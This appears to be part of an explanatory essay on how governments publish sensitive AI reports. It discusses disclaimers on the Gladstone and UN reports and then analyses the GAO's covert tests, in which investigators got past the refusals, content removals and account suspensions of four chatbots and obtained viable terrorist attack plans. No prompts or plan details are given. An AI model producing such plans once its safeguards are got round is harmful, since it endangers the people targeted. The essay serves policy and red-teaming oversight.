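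A simple, direct test would be to give people the same news story with the disclaimer in the headline, in the fifth paragraph or nowhere, then ask them that day and again two months later whether the government holds the view reported. Central banks would be good partners because their economists publish many working papers with this kind of disclaimer, and journalists often report on those papers.

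### The case for disclaimers, and the charge against them

Even a disclaimer that many readers miss can be useful, because it lets authors write things that officials could not sign. The State Department could hardly have proposed in its own name prison sentences for publishing AI models. If it could have published only what it agreed with, it would have had to cut the recommendation or shelve the report. The bureau wanted help deciding whether AI belonged among the risks it monitored, and a report edited to fit existing policy would have been little use for that.

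A disclaimer also settles disputes about what official policy is. If a foreign diplomat or an AI company had treated Gladstone's plan as American policy, the department could have pointed to the disclaimer on the first page. Careful journalists can quote it too, as TIME did.

Critics can fairly reply that an agency gets publicity from a report without taking responsibility for it. The charge is stronger against the UN because senior officials signed forewords to *Algorithms and Terrorism* and spoke at its launch, even though the disclaimer said that its findings might not be the UN's. The UN can take credit for an early warning if terrorists make heavy use of AI, or say that the views were never its own if they do not.

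The State Department gained less from the Gladstone report. It did not answer TIME's questions, and when CNN asked, its official distanced the department from the text. The contractor probably benefited more, because a four-person company gets far more attention for a "government-commissioned" report than for one of its own.

The department did avoid responsibility in another way, by not telling TIME what it had decided after spending $250,000 on advice about whether to monitor AI. The disclaimer was true and let the authors write freely, but the department still had a duty to reply to them.

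### What works better

The most useful addition to a disclaimer is a published reply from the government. By convention, the British government already responds to reports by House of Commons committees within two months. On that timetable, the State Department would have replied to Gladstone by the middle of May 2024. It could have accepted or rejected each recommendation, or postponed a decision, and explained why in a sentence.

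A reasoned reply may also stay in readers' minds longer than a standard sentence. The theories of persuasion that Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed predict that a cue people take in without effort influences them only briefly. "We reject a legal limit on computing power because it would push developers abroad" gives readers something to think about, although the experiments did not test replies of this kind. Officials can write evasive replies, and newspapers may ignore a response that arrives after interest in the story has faded. A preliminary reply on the day of publication would get more attention, even if it settled only two or three recommendations.

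Publishers can also describe a text's status in a phrase short enough for a headline. "Commissioned" and "US-funded" appeared in four of the six headlines about Gladstone, probably because they are so short. A press release headed "Consultants urge State Department to limit AI training" would give editors a short phrase that is hard to misread, because "urge" implies that the department has not yet decided. The UN bodies could also have put their own judgement before the survey and described the survey as the opinion of 27 invited experts.

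Reporters seem more likely to repeat a caveat when it is attached to a particular number. Gladstone asked experts at AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan told CNN's readers that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

An old report needs a visible date wherever people are likely to find it, including the cover, the website and lists of publications. If the technology has since changed, the publisher can add a line such as "Published in June 2021, before the release of ChatGPT". This takes almost no effort and would probably have prevented most of the mistakes of 2025.

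When outlets still get it wrong, the publisher can ask for a correction. Business Standard's article still described the report as new in April 2026, almost ten months after it appeared. A short email from UNICRI's press office might have fixed the date and the headline before other writers relied on them.

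## A worked example: the US audit office's covert tests of AI platforms

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published two reports on AI misuse in autumn 2026. For one, investigators secretly got four popular AI platforms to plan terrorist attacks, then had to decide how much of the results to publish. The other, on AI and computer security, relied on incidents that were already public. GAO presents the findings of both as its own, so neither needs a disclaimer that the views are not the agency's.

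### How GAO ran the tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and harm the economy. GAO audit director Kevin Walsh explained in an interview, covered by FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), that secretly testing companies' products was a departure for GAO, which normally reviews the work of government agencies.

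After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It selected the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) based on usage statistics. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the results A to D. It tested each platform once without telling the companies, which was sensible because a company that expects a test can watch for it.

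Each test involved many prompts. Walsh said that GAO had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. GAO got past the safeguards each time, and every platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

GAO worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could safely check, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. The Associated Press reporter Mascaro (2026) writes in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the investigators found some mistakes. In one case the roads were in the wrong place, and in another the investigators noticed an obstacle at the site. GAO still judged all four plans "viable", by which it meant sufficient to carry out an attack even with mistakes.

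### What GAO printed and what it held back

| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | The names of all four | Which platform produced which plan |
| Prompts | That they triggered safeguards, which GAO then got past | The prompts themselves |
| Plans | The type of attack, the kind of target and how precise the suggested timing was | The detailed instructions and exact places |
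| One platform's timeline | A re-creation with redactions | The redacted parts |
| One platform's image | A modified version | The original |
| One platform's map | A simulation | The original |

According to FedScoop, Walsh said GAO left out the prompts and the "recipes" for safety reasons. Withholding the prompts is easy to defend. They are tools for getting past safeguards, and some might still work on the same platforms or others. Lawmakers can understand the finding without them, and GAO could send them privately to the engineers who need them.

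The modified image and the simulated map are also good choices. They show that the platforms could illustrate a plan as well as describe it, and readers don't need the originals to understand that.

The timeline is harder to justify, because the redactions leave the order of the steps and other text readable. Lawmakers may need to know that a platform scheduled the preparations as well as the attack, but GAO could have told them that in one sentence. To show how thorough the platform was, GAO could have printed an equally detailed timeline for something harmless, such as a school fair.

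After GAO released the report, it had little chance of withdrawing any of it from circulation. US government works have no copyright, and GAO states that anyone may reproduce the report in full without permission. Hassan's office also put a copy on her Senate website.

### Whom the missing names protect

GAO named all four platforms and reported that each produced a viable plan, so an attacker has little reason to guess which one is "Platform A". A guess would have a one in four chance of being right. Matching the labels to the names would reveal only which scenario each platform received and how it responded on one occasion in the spring.

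GAO gave the same upper limit of 12 hours for defeating each of the four platforms. Withholding the platforms' names would prevent more misuse if GAO had published how hard each one was to defeat, as AISI did for the two pseudonymous systems in its Trends Report.

Withholding the names does more to protect the companies from blame. Some of this protection is fair, because GAO tested each platform once, on only one of two very different tasks, so the results cannot support a ranking. Newspapers would probably have published one anyway if GAO had named the platforms. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that GAO redacted model information to prevent misuse, but avoiding an inaccurate ranking is a better reason to withhold the names.

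GAO could make a fair comparison by testing every platform three times on each of the two scenarios. That would take 24 runs, or less than 288 hours if each run again took less than 12. Checking all 24 plans with site visits and experts would take much longer, but GAO could check a sample. It could then name the platforms after giving the companies time to improve their safeguards.

Random assignment made the tests fairer by keeping GAO from choosing a scenario in which it expected a particular platform to do badly. But it does not solve the problem of comparison, because with only two platforms per scenario, nobody can tell whether results differ because of the platforms or the tasks.

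### What four successes can show

One success is enough to prove that someone can defeat a platform's safeguards, so GAO's tests established this for four platforms regardless of sample size.

The tests are much weaker evidence of how often an attempt would succeed. If each attempt had an even chance, all four would succeed only one time in 16, so a low success rate on every platform is unlikely. But if two in three attempts succeeded on each platform, all four would still succeed about one time in five, so GAO's results cannot distinguish such platforms from ones where every attempt succeeds. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, notes that GAO described the sample as not statistically significant.

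A platform can refuse most dangerous requests and still fail, because an attacker can keep asking until they get what they need. Walsh said one company had classified about a third of the prompts' results as harmless answers, a third as refusals and another share as redirections towards something less harmful. He remarked that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but added that GAO still got the information it wanted. The shares were rough, but if only 5% of 300 answers fell outside these groups, that would be 15 answers, possibly enough for a plan.

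GAO's published design doesn't include a comparison group of people who tried to make similar plans without AI, which it would have needed to measure uplift. GAO acknowledged that the information itself "wasn't new", so any uplift came from the time saved. The hours the platforms took come from the tests, but the weeks or months GAO compared them with are an estimate.

The size of the uplift depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose a plan takes 12 hours with a chatbot. If the same person would otherwise need six 40-hour weeks, the chatbot makes the work 20 times as fast. If they would need only three eight-hour days, it makes the work twice as fast. Lawmakers might well respond differently to the two results.

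GAO also wrote that AI is empowering less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. That may be true, but professional investigators with access to experts ran these tests. A beginner might not know what to ask, or might not notice when a map was wrong. GAO acknowledged that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

A follow-up study could measure the difference without producing another attack plan. Researchers could ask beginners to plan a complicated but harmless event, half with a chatbot and half with only a search engine, and have professionals grade the plans. The results would show how much time AI saves in planning, though not how much effort it takes to get past safeguards.

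### The companies' part

GAO dated the report 16 October and released it 33 days later, on 18 November. Its summary page lists both dates but doesn't explain the gap. GAO normally lets the member of Congress who requested a report hold it back for up to 30 days, which probably accounts for most of the delay. The congressional elections fell between the two dates, and by the release date Hassan was due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in January. That made the findings more newsworthy, but it does not show that anyone chose the date for that reason.

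The companies had commented by the time GAO completed the report, so they had at least a month to improve their safeguards before the public learned of the tests. The more important delay is between the spring tests and the day each company received enough detail to act. According to ABC News, GAO shared its findings with the companies "upon request".

Testers should send each company the full conversations from its own platform as soon as testing ends, so that repairs don't depend on the company asking for the results. A company that doesn't know about the tests can't ask, and one that has just heard about them may not know what to ask for. Sending each company only its own conversations also avoids revealing its competitors' weaknesses. Testers should privately warn the owners of places named in the plans too, since those owners can change their security whatever the AI companies do.

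GAO printed comments from all four companies in appendices that take up 14 of the report's 61 pages. Anthropic's section has six pages and SpaceXAI's has one. GAO added its own section evaluating the comments. This is fairer than a summary by GAO alone, because readers can see the companies' objections in their own words and then judge GAO's answers.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised the most substantial objections. It said it could not verify GAO's findings, and it disputed the comparison between models. But it accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and wrote that "we take the finding seriously". It said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can be defeated.

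Anthropic's objection about verification has some merit. Outsiders cannot check the full evidence, and a company can check it only if it can identify the conversations. But GAO discussed more than 300 prompts in detail with at least one company, so verification was possible in principle. GAO could have given each company the conversations from its platform and reported whether the company confirmed them.

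Google said it was continuing to improve its models and that GAO had tested earlier ones. OpenAI referred to "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. FedScoop reported that all four companies said their products had improved since the tests. This may be true, but GAO would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the improvements would have stopped it.

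### What Congress can do with the findings

In December 2025 GAO had already given lawmakers a general warning that generative AI can produce harmful content, including advice on building weapons. The covert tests added evidence that the most widely used products could produce such content. Hassan told reporters that one of her first hearings in the new Congress would cover AI risks and ways to improve safety, according to Mascaro.

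For a law that applies to all large AI companies, Congress would need to know which safeguards worked best, but not which platform wrote which plan. GAO's summary table combines three very different responses in one row: refusing a request, removing information and suspending an account. A suspension shows that a company noticed something suspicious about a user, whereas a refusal may mean only that the model declined one question. GAO could have listed these responses separately for each platform, using letters in place of names, without identifying anyone.

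The report ends with concluding observations and has no recommendations section. This fits Hassan's request for a description of the problem, but it leaves her committee to work out the remedy. GAO chose the four platforms by popularity, and all of them run on their companies' own servers. The results therefore do not show what Congress should do about models that people can download, where no company can suspend an account.

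If members of Congress need the prompts or the names, GAO could give them a restricted version. It already has a web page for restricted reports. Committee members could then question each company in a closed session about its own results.

GAO concluded that misuse of the technology was a growing risk. Hassan went further, saying that without action by Congress, an AI-assisted major attack was "a question of when — not if". GAO's tests show one way somebody could plan an attack, but not who would try it or how likely they would be to succeed. ABC News reported some evidence about intent. Authorities said that gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan mass shootings, and Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. Even these cases do not show whether AI made possible an attack that would not have happened otherwise.

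### What the press added

The Associated Press and ABC News had evidently received the report in advance, because both published long stories at about 5 a.m. on the day of its release. The extra time let them include the companies' replies. ABC News also explained that GAO had tested each platform only once. Mascaro's story left this out, along with GAO's remark that the information was not new, but it did mention the mistakes in the plans.

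ABC News repeated several details of the plans that do not appear in GAO's summary, including some of the preparations. The full report was public, so the story did not reveal anything GAO had redacted, but it brought those details to many people who would never read a 61-page audit. Publishers should expect this, since journalists look for the most vivid passages, which are seldom in the summary. Before release, a colleague could write the most alarming news story that the text allows. The publisher could then remove any detail that the story uses and defenders do not need.

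Descriptions of the safeguards also differed. GAO said in its summary that its prompts had triggered the safeguards and that it had then got past them. In *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, Dille (2026) wrote for Nextgov that the safeguards had "failed to prevent" investigators from developing plans. Dille's wording is accurate, and Walsh himself said the safeguards "didn't work". But a reader who sees only Dille's phrase may think the platforms complied at once.

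In GAO's video, Walsh said that the products were "not fully in the control of the companies", which goes beyond the test results. Viewers will naturally take this as GAO's position because he was speaking for the agency. A publisher should prepare its spokespeople as carefully as it words its written material.

FedScoop made a smaller mistake when it reported that both plans against the grid used the same method. GAO's table lists a different method for each. The error does little harm, but a short table in the press release might have prevented it.

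The headlines mostly got the source right. ABC News correctly called the text a "government report", but some readers may assume that it represents the Trump administration's view. GAO works for Congress and is independent of the White House. The phrase "congressional auditors" would be just as short and much clearer.

### The cybersecurity assessment

GAO's other report faced fewer of these problems. Its science and technology assessment team began the work in May 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, an entry in the project list of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices. The team set out to learn how AI has affected attackers' capabilities, how defenders use it and benefit from it, what difficulties defenders face in using it, and which policies could help.

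The assessment, published in November, relies on incidents that others had already described, so GAO had no new attack plans to redact. Readers can look up the incidents and decide whether GAO interpreted them correctly, which they cannot do with the covert tests. A well-chosen collection of successful attacks can still show criminals which methods are worth copying, but professional criminals probably follow such incidents already.

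Published incidents have their own weaknesses as evidence. They include only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and companies often prefer to keep quiet. They also become available only after an attack. Waiting for one may be tolerable for fraud or stolen data but not for a bombing, so GAO had a good reason to test for bomb plans itself.

The cybersecurity assessment is also more useful to a lawmaker drafting a bill, because it covers policy options and the benefits of AI to defenders, while the covert tests covered only what a malicious user could obtain. A ban on a hacking tool, for example, might also take it away from defenders such as the people who test hospital networks.

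Congress will have to wait longer for a review of how police and intelligence agencies are responding. Representative August Pfluger, who sponsored the House bill on terrorists' use of generative AI, asked GAO for one in March 2026. Pfluger (2026) warned in his request letter that violent extremists would "inevitably seek inventive ways" to exploit the technology. He also asked how agencies work with technology companies to disrupt misuse, according to MeriTalk's *Rep Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*. GAO accepted the request but told MeriTalk that it could not start until staff finished other assignments.
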